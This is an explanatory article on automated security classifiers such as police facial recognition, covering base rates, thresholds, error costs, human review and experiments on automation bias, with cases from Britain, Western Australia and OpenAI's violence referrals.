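# Automated classification in security decisions: error costs, automation bias and human review

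## What security classifiers do and where people review them

Automated classification in security uses software to sort people, objects or events by whether they may be a threat or may match someone the authorities are looking for. Police forces, border agencies, airports, intelligence services and armed forces use it, as do companies that run large online services. The software, called a classifier, puts each item into a category such as "match" or "no match", usually by comparing a number with a cut-off. Most of these organisations say that a person examines the result and makes the final decision, and they present this review as a safeguard against the software's mistakes. How well the safeguard works depends on how often the software errs, what the reviewer can see, and how much information the reviewer has that the software lacks.

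### A police search, from image to arrest

Police in England and Wales routinely use retrospective facial recognition, which means comparing a stored image of an unknown person with a database after an event. An officer investigating a crime obtains a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera or a video doorbell, and sends it to a specially trained operator. The software converts the face into a numerical template and compares it with the templates of known people. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, each comparison produces a similarity score, and the operator receives a list of the most similar faces. The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) says that the operator then decides whether any face is a match and passes any match to an investigating officer, who makes further checks.

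The main collection, the Police National Database, holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody, and forces search it around 25,000 times a month, according to the government's summary of an independent test, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025). POST gives a lower figure of over 16.5 million photographs. Police rules treat a search result as intelligence, not evidence. Before acting on a result, officers must look for corroborating evidence that does not come from the system that produced the match.

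The procedure can work quickly. A government factsheet, also titled *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), describes how South Wales Police searched camera images of a man who had followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. They arrested Craig Walters within 48 hours, and a court jailed him for life.

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his custody photograph with Thames Valley Police footage of a suspect in a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes. *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, by Wilding and Booth, reported that officers handcuffed him at his home in Southampton, 100 miles from the burglary, and held him for close to ten hours. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime. Police had his photograph only because they had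 arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out, and then released him without further action.

Investigating officers looked at the faces before the arrest. Thames Valley Police said the arrest rested on the officers' "own visual assessment" that Choudhury was the man in the footage, and denied that it was unlawful. Yet the force had also told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". These statements could both be true if the software picked out the wrong man and the officers agreed with it. Choudhury, who is claiming damages, says the suspect looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard, and that the officers who came to interview him had already seen from the pictures that he was not the burglar. If his account is accurate, police officers compared the same two faces twice and reached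 opposite conclusions.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier gives each thing it examines a number, called a *score*. If the score is above a set *threshold*, the system raises an *alert* to signal that a person or object may be a threat or a match. POST reports that thresholds in facial recognition lie between 0 and 1, and that some police systems for scanning crowds use 0.6.

A *false positive* is an alert about someone or something that is not a threat or not a match, such as the alert about Choudhury. A *false negative* is a real threat or match that the system does not flag, or whose alert a person dismisses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more wanted people, and lowering it does the reverse. The police choose the threshold because the software cannot determine which error is worse.

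*Human review* is a person's examination of an automated output before anyone acts on it. In a retrospective search, this is difficult because the software lists faces that resemble the suspect, so a stranger who ranks first out of 19 million photographs may well look much like him. An officer who compares the two pictures again is partly repeating the software's comparison. A record of where the man was on the day of the burglary provides information that his face cannot. The police rules therefore ask for corroboration as well as a second look. However, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a 2026 release from the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reports that some less experienced investigators did not understand this requirement.

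Reviewers can also show *automation bias*, which means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe two kinds of error it causes in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. In a *commission error*, a person acts on wrong automated advice. The paper's example is the British Post Office, where managers trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence against it, and 736 people who ran local branches were wrongfully prosecuted. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. In the paper's example, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky in 2016, and the driver, who was watching a film, did not brake either.

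The opposite fault is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting automated advice that is more reliable than one's own judgement. A screener who has seen a hundred false alarms may dismiss the next alert. Whether this is algorithm aversion or a sensible response to a poor machine depends on how accurate the machine's advice is.

A wrongful arrest does not by itself prove automation bias. The officers in the Choudhury case may have trusted the software too much, or they may have been poor at comparing unfamiliar faces and would have made the same mistake with a photograph from any other source. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing how people judge the same material with and without the automated advice.

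### The main uses

Security organisations put classifiers to work on very different material, and the reviewer's position differs with it.

| Task | What the software classifies | Who reviews | What action follows | What an error does, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage X-rays | Shapes and materials in the image of a bag | A security screener | Staff clear the bag or search it | A false positive delays a passenger; a false negative lets a weapon or explosive through and endangers everyone on board |
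| Passenger risk rules and watchlists | Names, travel records and booking details | A border or security officer | Officers admit, question, search or turn away the traveller | A false positive can cost a traveller the journey, sometimes repeatedly; a false negative admits a dangerous person |
| Live facial recognition | Faces passing a camera, against a watchlist | A police officer nearby | The officer ignores the alert, or stops and perhaps arrests the person | A false positive exposes a passer-by to a police stop; a false negative lets a wanted person walk on |
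| Retrospective facial recognition | A stored image of an unknown person, against a database | A trained operator, then an investigator | Police investigate, arrest or drop the lead | A false positive can put an innocent person in a cell; a false negative leaves an offender unidentified |
| Military target identification | Radar tracks, images and other sensor data | A weapon operator, analyst or commander | Forces attack, keep watching or hold fire | A false positive can kill civilians or friendly troops; a false negative can let an attack succeed |
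| Flags for violent threats online | Messages and patterns of account activity | Company staff | The company dismisses the flag, bans the user or tells the police | A false positive can bring police to a harmless user's door; a false negative leaves possible victims without warning |

The table does not show whether the reviewer sees everything or only the alerts, which is a large difference between the systems. A screener at a cabin-baggage checkpoint commonly looks at the image of every bag and can spot a knife that the software missed. Hold baggage often passes through machines that clear most bags themselves and send a screener only the images that set off an alarm. In live facial recognition, the officer sees only alerts. Officers on the street could reject some of the false positives, but they have no chance to correct the mistake when the system fails to recognise a wanted person,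 because it immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it does not match. POST reports that live systems scanned 4.6 million faces across England and Wales in 2024.

Flagging online accounts is the newest of these uses and the one in which a private company does the review. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, describes its process. Classifiers and other automated tools pick out conversations that may involve violence. Trained staff read the flagged material in context and dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

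A case therefore faces two thresholds, one in the software and one in the staff's judgment and written guidance, and it can meet the first but not the second. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that in June 2025 OpenAI's detection efforts identified the account of a teenager in British Columbia for "furtherance of violent activities". The company considered telling the Canadian police, but it found no credible or imminent planning and banned the account instead. In February 2026, according to police, the same person killed her mother and stepbrother at the family home in Tumbler Ridge and then attacked a nearby school. Eight people died before she killed herself.

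By the definition above, this was a false negative at the point of referral, because the software raised an alert and people decided that it did not warrant a call to the police. That does not settle whether the decision was unreasonable given what the staff knew in June, and it is unknown whether a call would have prevented the killings. The company's reasons for a high bar, reported in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), were that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns. OpenAI has since disclosed that it made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. As Rijo points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), it gave no baseline for comparison, and a count of referrals alone cannot show how many were justified or how many dangerous users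 the staff did not refer.

### Approval, interruption and appeal

Organisations use the phrase "human oversight" for at least three arrangements, which fail in different ways.

Under *approval*, nothing happens until a person agrees to it. Engineers and lawyers often call this a "human in the loop", and Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* describes it as inserting a person between the machine and its effects in the world. British police say, for example, that when facial recognition flags someone, an officer decides whether to approach them and must form reasonable grounds before making an arrest. If the officer does nothing, the alert lapses. Approval takes staff time for every alert, and it protects nobody if the reviewer agrees out of habit.

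Under *interruption*, the system proceeds unless a person stops it. Some air-defence weapons have an automatic mode that works this way, because an incoming missile may leave only seconds for a decision. An operator who does nothing therefore allows the system's error to go ahead. Which arrangement is used depends partly on the organisation. Kahn and colleagues compare how the US Army manages its Patriot missile system with how the US Navy manages AEGIS, its shipboard combat system. They describe the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human, and attribute such differences to doctrine, training and procedure as well as technology. An officer who must approve an action within a few seconds, on a screen that shows little besides the system's recommendation, has formal control but may have no more practical control than an operator who can only interrupt.

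In an *appeal*, a person reviews the case after the action. OpenAI, for example, reviews bans when users appeal. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but Tech Policy Press notes that it gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of a review after the event. Appeals can use information that no one had at the time of the alert, including the affected person's account, but they cannot undo a night in a cell or a death in a missile strike. They reveal false positives but not false negatives, because a dangerous person whom the system missed has no reason to complain.

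Many systems combine these arrangements. OpenAI's staff assess a flag before a ban and hear appeals afterwards. Choudhury's arrest followed an approval step, and he then complained through the police complaints process and claimed damages.

### Catching errors and keeping someone answerable

Officials and scholars give two main reasons for having a person in the process. One is that the person will catch errors. According to the British government's guide, a trained officer's check makes it "far less likely" that the police will arrest the wrong person. This claim can be tested, and it is true to the extent that reviewers reject false positives more often than they reject correct matches.

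The other reason is that there should be a person or organisation that made the decision, can explain it and can bear the consequences. The government's factsheet says that facial recognition "is not automated decision making", because officers and operators always decide what to do with a suggested match. That statement assigns responsibility to those people, and it would remain correct even if the officers agreed with every match the software proposed.

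The law article *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) divides these purposes more finely. Under correction, it lists fixing plain errors, adjusting for particular situations and countering bias. It treats justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of the people affected and providing accountability as separate roles. The distinction matters because a reviewer can be well placed for one role but not another. A clerk who signs each decision may be easy to hold to account but have no means of finding a mistake.

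People can therefore still be held answerable for a decision when human review fails to catch an error. The officers' visual check did not keep Choudhury out of custody, but because of it Thames Valley Police had to defend the arrest as its own officers' decision, and he can sue the force. The Tumbler Ridge case is similar. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on suits alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. Whatever the courts find, they can ask who made the decision and on what grounds, and people at the company will have to answer.

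One objection to relying on this second reason is that an organisation can place a person at the end of an automated process mainly to absorb the blame, and give that person too little time or information to change anything. Kahn and colleagues describe something similar on American roads, where the law often treats the driver as the responsible party, although federal safety investigators concluded that Tesla's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. The driver can then be held responsible for a failure that the design helped to cause. Crootof and colleagues conclude that policymakers should regulate the whole "human-in-the-loop system" instead of adding a person and assuming that the person will cope. For a police search, that would mean setting rules for the software's threshold, the operator's training and the evidence an investigator must gather before an arrest. The force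 would be accountable for all three, alongside the officer who made the final decision.

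## Base rates, thresholds and the cost of errors

When reviewers see only the classifier's alerts, the share of those alerts that are correct limits what the review can achieve. That share depends heavily on how rare real threats are. In an airport or a city crowd, real threats are so rare that even a classifier with a low error rate can raise far more false alerts than true ones.

### How rarity lowers precision

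The *base rate* is the share of real threats, or real matches, among everything the software screens. The *detection rate* is the share of those real threats that the software flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. An officer responding to an alert needs to know the *precision*, which is the share of alerts that are correct.

Precision follows from the other three. Call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f. Among N cases there are N × b real threats, of which the software flags N × b × d. There are N × (1 − b) harmless cases, of which it flags N × (1 − b) × f. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts removes N:

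precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, applied to alerts.

Suppose an airport system screens 1,000,000 travellers, 10 of whom are real threats. If it detects 90% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless travellers, it will flag, on average, 9 threats and about 10,000 harmless travellers. Only about one alert in 1,100 will concern a real threat, which is a precision of about 0.09%. People who hear that the software is wrong about only 1% of harmless travellers often assume that a flagged traveller is probably dangerous, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

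If the software caught all ten threats, precision would rise only from 0.09% to 0.1%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 0.18%. For half the alerts to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about nine harmless travellers in a million.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated what share of alarms would be false in software that detects computer break-ins. He assumed a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion and gave a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it gave a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that such systems are limited mainly by their ability to suppress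 false alarms, rather than their ability to recognise intrusions. He acknowledged that his frequencies were assumptions, but the same calculation gives a similar result for any target that is equally rare.

The same test can therefore be useful in one population and nearly useless in another. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review for the US government, compared two imaginary groups of 10,000 people taking a lie-detector test. In a group of criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed were guilty, depending on the threshold. In a group of security employees that included ten spies, between 0.5% and 5% of those who failed were spies. A threshold strict enough to catch eight of the ten spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. These figures assume a test more accurate than the Council expected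 any real polygraph to be.

Investigators can make a classifier's matches more reliable by using it on a short list of people who already have some connection to the crime. The base rate is much higher on that list than among people passing a street camera, so a match from an equally accurate classifier is more likely to be correct.

### What a reviewer removes and what a reviewer adds

Suppose the airport now employs staff to examine every alert. They clear 95% of the false alerts but also wrongly clear 10% of the true ones. On average, about 500 false alerts and 8.1 true ones remain in each batch. Precision rises to 1.6%, nearly eighteen times what the software achieved alone, but 62 of every 63 travellers the staff still consider suspicious are harmless.

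Reviewing these alerts at five minutes each takes about 834 hours, or more than a hundred eight-hour shifts. Staff under that pressure may stop examining every alert, and the result then depends on what they do with the ones they skip.

| What the staff do | True alerts upheld | False alerts upheld | Precision | Threats missed, out of 10 | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% | 1 | none |
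| Examine every alert | 8.1 | about 500 | 1.6% | 1.9 | 834 hours |
| Accept half unexamined, examine the rest | 8.55 | about 5,250 | 0.16% | 1.45 | 417 hours |
| Dismiss half unexamined, examine the rest | 4.05 | about 250 | 1.6% | 5.95 | 417 hours |

Accepting half the alerts without examining them removes most of the benefit of review. Precision falls to about 0.16%, because 5,000 false alerts get through unexamined, compared with only 250 that pass review.

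Dismissing half the alerts is more dangerous and harder to notice. It removes the same proportion of true and false alerts, so precision stays at 1.6% while the share of threats missed rises to almost six in ten. An auditor who checked only the upheld alerts would find the hasty staff as precise as the careful ones.

Reviewers who see only alerts cannot catch a threat that the software failed to flag. The detection rate of the whole process is therefore the software's rate multiplied by the reviewers' rate, here 90% × 90%, or 81%. It can at most equal the software's rate, and only if the reviewers never dismiss a true alert. An agency can compensate by lowering the software's threshold and relying on its staff to remove the extra false positives. If that doubled the false-positive rate, the staff would need almost 1,700 hours. The software's detection rate is not a limit where people examine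 everything, as screeners of cabin baggage commonly do.

Axelsson found no experiments in computer security on how people respond to a queue of alarms that are almost all false. He relied instead on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. He believed that a security officer facing such a queue would soon learn to ignore every alarm. This prediction is much less certain than his arithmetic, but it makes the last row of the table a realistic danger.

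### Look-alikes and second opinions

The eighteenfold improvement depends on the staff clearing 95% of the false alerts that the software raises. They might do this in a training exercise with randomly chosen pairs of strangers but do much worse at work, because a face classifier flags the strangers who most resemble people on the list. If they rejected only half of these look-alikes, about 5,000 false alerts would remain and precision would be about 0.16%.

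In statistical terms, the two tests are not independent. A second test is most useful when its errors have different causes from the first test's, which is seldom true of a second look at the same photographs. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, extends the point to witnesses. If the software selects an innocent look-alike and detectives put his photograph in a line-up, a witness who picks him out has not supplied independent evidence, because the software's choice determined whom the witness saw.

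Reviewers may also see the software's similarity score. Officers checking an alert in Western Australia consider it as well as the pictures, according to *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the Western Australia Police Force's web page about its recent trial. To the extent that the score sways them, they are counting the same evidence twice.

The size of the database makes the problem worse. If each comparison with the wrong person has the same small chance of producing a match, the false-match rate, then:

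expected false matches per search = number of images × false-match rate

At a false-match rate of one in a million, a search of 5,000 images would produce on average one false match in every 200 searches. A single search of the 19 million photographs in Britain's Police National Database would produce about 19. Real rates vary, because relatives and people of similar age and appearance match more often, but a larger database still contains more look-alikes. It is also more likely to include the offender, but if it doesn't, every candidate on the list is the wrong person.

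A match that would happen by chance only once in a million comparisons can therefore be weak evidence. Suppose the offender is among the 19 million and the software has a 90% chance of matching him. On average the search returns 0.9 correct matches and 19 false ones, so a given match has about a 4.5% chance of being right.

Suppose investigators then check phone records and find that a matched person's phone was near the scene. This would be true of 90% of offenders but of only one in 1,000 people the software wrongly matched. The expected number of correct matches that pass this check is 0.81, and the expected number of false ones is 0.019, so the probability that the person is the offender rises to about 98%. The figures are invented, but they show how much corroboration, which British police rules require, can strengthen a match.

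### When to act on an alert

Precision tells an officer how likely an alert is to be correct, but not how likely it has to be before the officer should act. That depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the person is a real threat, C_FP the cost of acting against a harmless person and C_FN the cost of failing to act against a real threat. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

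p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The rule measures each cost against that of the correct decision, and it assumes that acting would prevent the harm.

Different actions need different thresholds because they do different amounts of harm to an innocent person. Suppose that missing a threat does 10,000 units of harm, while a harmless traveller suffers 1 unit from a second look, 50 from a search and 2,000 from an arrest. A second look is then worthwhile when the probability of a threat is above 0.01%, a search above 0.5% and an arrest above about 17%. In the airport example, the probability is 0.09% after the software's alert, which is enough for a second look, and 1.6% if the alert survives the review, which justifies a search. An arrest would require new evidence, perhaps from the search, because nothing in the images could raise the probability to 17%.

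A classifier's score is not the probability that its alert is correct. A similarity score of 0.64, for example, does not mean there is a 64% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. An agency can translate scores into probabilities only by recording how often alerts at each score prove correct, and those probabilities will change if the agency moves the cameras from a police station to a shopping street, where wanted people are rarer.

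In Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*, Rob Watts, the president of the facial recognition company Corsight AI, gave an informal version of the rule. He said that a shopping mall with 40 million visitors a year would want alerts only when the software was very certain, because its guards could not handle many false alerts. Police hunting an armed murderer would want to examine any relevant footage, even if the algorithm was "only 90 percent sure". He is right that the two cases call for different thresholds, but 90% is a very high threshold for looking at footage. If a few minutes of viewing might help to catch a murderer, the rule would justify it at a probability far below 1%.

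At the other extreme, an agency can treat a missed attack as so terrible that no lead is too weak to pursue. In the Brennan Center's *Chasing Ghosts Interview Transcript*, the political scientist John Mueller says that the FBI did this after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its director ordered agents to follow up every terrorism lead, where previously they had sorted the leads and dropped the worst. In terms of the rule, C_FN had become so large that the threshold fell almost to zero. A threshold that is too low can cause misses as well as false positives, because investigators' time is limited and worthless leads take it away from better ones. In *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), the National Research Council similarly expected that searching large databases for unusual patterns that might reveal a plot would produce enough false leads to exhaust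 any reasonable supply of investigators.

### Who bears the costs

The people who choose a threshold rarely suffer from both kinds of mistake. False positives mainly harm the people whom the system flags. The National Research Council observed in 2008 that the data in a search for terrorists come mostly from ordinary, law-abiding citizens. Some people are flagged repeatedly because they closely resemble someone on a watchlist. False negatives harm the victims of an attack and the officials whom the public blames for failing to prevent it. Officials who expect severe blame for a missed attack and little for a thousand unnecessary stops have a reason to set the threshold lower than the public might choose.

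In its polygraph report, the National Research Council warned that false positives could harm national security as well as individual liberty, because agencies would lose capable employees and discourage others from applying. It also warned that a passed test could create a false sense of security and lead agencies to relax their other precautions. Some agencies appeared to avoid false positives by setting a "friendly" threshold at which almost nobody failed. Such a test catches few spies, and its main value, if any, is deterrence.

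People disagree about C_FP even when a false positive leads only to a brief stop. The Western Australian police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that the wrong alerts in his force's trial had led to conversations and questions but no arrests or complaints, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). Sarah Schwartz, the legal director of Australia's Human Rights Law Centre, replied that each of these wrong matches was a real person whom police might detain, question or investigate because of an algorithm's mistake.

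Critics object that no such number exists, because a life, a night in a cell and a loss of privacy cannot be put on one scale. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* makes this argument about the Australian trial, saying there is "no hard metric" for weighing lost privacy against public safety. The cost rule also omits any cost to people whom the cameras scanned without raising an alert, although some of them object to the scanning itself. Because the rule adds up costs across a population, it can also justify a heavy burden on a few people for a small benefit to many.

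A related objection is that some actions are wrong regardless of the cost calculation. The National Research Council's 2008 report started from the premise that the terrorist threat, though serious, did not justify breaking existing law, and it concluded that officials should never arrest or search anyone solely on the result of data mining. Such a prohibition does not depend on the ratio of two costs. Even if a police force calculated that arresting everyone above the 1.6% threshold was worthwhile, the arrests would be unlawful wherever the law requires stronger grounds.

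These objections show that the rule cannot decide by itself what the state may do, but someone still has to choose a threshold, and any choice implies a judgement about the costs of errors. A force that arrested people at a probability of 1.6% would be acting as if failing to arrest a real threat were at least 62 times as bad as arresting an innocent person. Stating that ratio lets the public dispute it. The National Research Council regarded the weighting as a value judgement and recommended in 2003 that elected officials or their appointees make it, with scientists explaining the consequences of each choice.

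### Error rates and their denominators

A police trial in Western Australia shows how the same mistakes can produce very different error rates, depending on what they are divided by. From 22 June 2026, police used cameras on or near marked vehicles to compare the faces of passers-by with a list of people they were looking for. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reports that after three months the system had scanned 905,117 faces and raised 209 alerts, eight of which were incorrect. Police reported an error rate of about 0.0009%, which is the eight incorrect alerts divided by all the faces scanned. The rate is 3.8% when they are divided by the number of alerts.

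The trial ended on 31 October, and the final figures on the Western Australia Police Force page show the same contrast.

| | Three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Incorrect alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Incorrect alerts as a share of faces | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Incorrect alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| Arrests | 79 | 122 |

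Both percentages are correct. Dividing the number of mistaken alerts by the number of faces scanned gives a passer-by's risk of a mistaken alert, about one in 153,000 per scan. An officer about to approach someone should instead divide by the number of alerts, which gives about a one in 32 chance that the person is not the one on the list. The force published only the smaller figure and described it as "reflecting a high level of system accuracy". Axelsson had advised against this practice in 2000, saying that analysts should judge false alarms against the number of real events they expect, not against the number of false alarms that could possibly occur.

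About 97% of the Australian system's alerts were correct, so low precision is not inevitable. By contrast, 2,554 of 2,632 alerts were wrong at a football final in Cardiff in 2017, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*. The Australian system had a false-positive rate of about 6.5 in a million, and at least one in every 4,900 faces belonged to someone on the list. A system with the same false-positive rate that detected 90% of its targets would have a precision of about 58% at the airport example's base rate of one in 100,000. A police force whose alerts are reliable with a broad list cannot assume that they will be as reliable when it looks for much rarer targets.

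In these figures, an alert counts as correct if the camera recognised a person on the list, which included people the police had no immediate reason to arrest. Half the alerts (146) identified registered sex offenders, and another ten led officers to people whose welfare they wanted to check. Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia proposed a stricter measure. According to Infobae, he argues that the error rate will be known only when the courts have dealt with the 122 people arrested, and that it would be 50% if half of them were not convicted. But a court may acquit someone whom the camera identified correctly, so his measure would provide some information about the quality of the arrests but little about the accuracy of the matches.

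Officers reviewed every alert before acting, yet Blanch said that each of the nine mistakes led to a conversation. If the nine include every false alert, reviewing the images and the score did not prevent any mistaken approaches. Speaking to the person did prevent a mistaken arrest, perhaps because it gave the officers information that the camera did not have. However, nine cases are too few to support a general conclusion, and the force may not have counted alerts that officers rejected on the screen.

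Claims about overall accuracy can mislead even more. Essex Police's software produced one false alert in 383,356 scans, and Biometric Update reported its accuracy as 99.9997%. That percentage comes from counting every scan except the false alert as a success, including any in which the software failed to recognise a wanted person. By this measure, a camera that never raised an alert would be 100% accurate. The share of alerts that were wrong, one in 61, is more relevant.

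### The misses that nobody counts

Police know how many of their alerts were wrong because officers check them, but hardly anyone checks the people who did not set off an alert. The UK government's table of *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) gives the number of faces seen, alerts and incorrect alerts, the size of the watchlist and the threshold, but not the number of wanted people the system missed. In one operation at the port of Holyhead, a single camera scanned passengers from ten sailings over three days. The system compared 2,038 faces with a list of 1,942 people and raised no alerts, and the table records an incorrect alert rate of zero. Nobody on the list may have travelled, or several may have done so without being recognised.

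Checking a random sample of unflagged people is a very inefficient way to find missed threats, because threats are so rare. In the airport example, the one threat that the software missed is among 989,991 unflagged travellers. If staff examined 10,000 of them at random, they would spend as long as they did on all the alerts and have about a 1% chance of including the right person, whom they might still fail to recognise.

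Privacy rules can prevent police from checking for missed matches afterwards. The Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) promises reviews of "detection accuracy", but it also requires the system to delete the biometric data of unmatched people immediately. The deletion protects more than a million passers-by, but it also prevents the force from later searching the data for wanted people whom the system failed to match.

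An agency can measure a system's "true recognition rate" by putting volunteers on a watchlist and sending them past the camera. The British government's definition of this rate, in *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, covers only people on the list who are known to have passed the camera. The rate for volunteers may be too high if wanted people hide their faces or if the police have only old photographs of them.

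There is no good equivalent of a volunteer for testing software that looks for terrorists. The National Research Council noted that a bank can often find out whether a transaction it flagged was fraudulent, whereas counterterrorism analysts rarely learn the truth about the people in their databases. They can test software on invented terrorists, whose behaviour reflects the testers' assumptions, or on past attackers, whose methods the next group may not copy. Misses usually come to light after an attack, as at Tumbler Ridge. The system may also have missed dangerous people who were caught in some other way or never carried out their plans, and those cases do not show how many.

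Even when there are real cases to test a classifier on, there may be very few. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* describes Skynet, a project in which the US National Security Agency used mobile phone data to look for terrorists. Its test used seven known terrorists and a random sample of 100,000 phone users. Analysts trained the software on six of the terrorists and then tested whether it could find the seventh among the ordinary users. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that there were too few known terrorists to train and test such a model. The arithmetic supports him, since even a classifier that found all seven people in a fair test could still miss up to about 35% of such people in use, at the usual 95% confidence level.

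## Experiments on how people use automated advice

The airport example assumed that staff judge every alert they examine on its merits and clear 95% of the false ones, but seeing the alert may change their judgement. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested this by planting errors in automated advice and, in the best designs, giving a second group the same task without the advice.

### A flight task with and without an aid

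*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports one of the founding experiments, which compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment of this design in detail. Eighty students each completed eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to stay aligned with a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and pressed another when a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press.

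Of the 100 events in a session, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in either way, but that the gauges and the map were always right. A student who checked them could therefore catch every mistake.

Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, although another passage of Skitka's report implies 35%. Students without the aid overlooked an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Commission errors were more common than omission errors. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

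| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| On the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| On the 12 events the aid got wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| On all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students without the aid had no wrong instructions to resist, so six of the twelve events in the second row were easier for them. Even so, the aid clearly made people better overall but much worse on the events it got wrong. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) argued that the gap between the groups "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. By Skitka's figures, though, removing the aid would have reduced the total number of correct responses.

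Whether the aid improves overall accuracy depends on how reliable it is. The aid raised the students' accuracy by about 13 percentage points on events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 points on the others. If those effects stayed the same, an aid that was right less than about 80% of the time would have lowered the students' overall accuracy. Overall accuracy also weights every event equally, which a security agency would not do if some of the missed events were attacks.

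The same figures show that the students added little to the aid. Following all of its instructions would have given a score of 88, and the students scored 88.67. They caught between five and six of its twelve errors, but they missed or mishandled about five events that it had announced correctly.

Experienced professionals make similar errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a product with that error rate, so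 the study measures how strongly a wrong suggestion influences radiologists, not how often they make errors at work.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ordinary practice in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. This led to unnecessary drug treatment in 10% of cases. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised study in which wrong advice from newer software, a large language model, also swayed physicians.

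Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed research on the subject with a focus on healthcare. They noted that most studies found clinicians performed better overall with decision-support software, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. Skitka found the same combination in the flight task.

### Saved effort, divided attention and trust

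People may follow automated advice to save the effort of checking, because they have too many other things to watch, or because they believe the machine is more reliable than they are. An agency that wants better reviewers needs to know which reason applies, because a reviewer who never looked at the contrary evidence has a different problem from one who looked and was not persuaded.

Skitka tried to separate these two possibilities with written scenarios. She asked 70 students to imagine that a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down 18 times, and was told each time how reliable the computer and the gauges were, with the reliabilities varying between choices. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Similar scenarios about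 a car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. In the engine scenario, the students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable.

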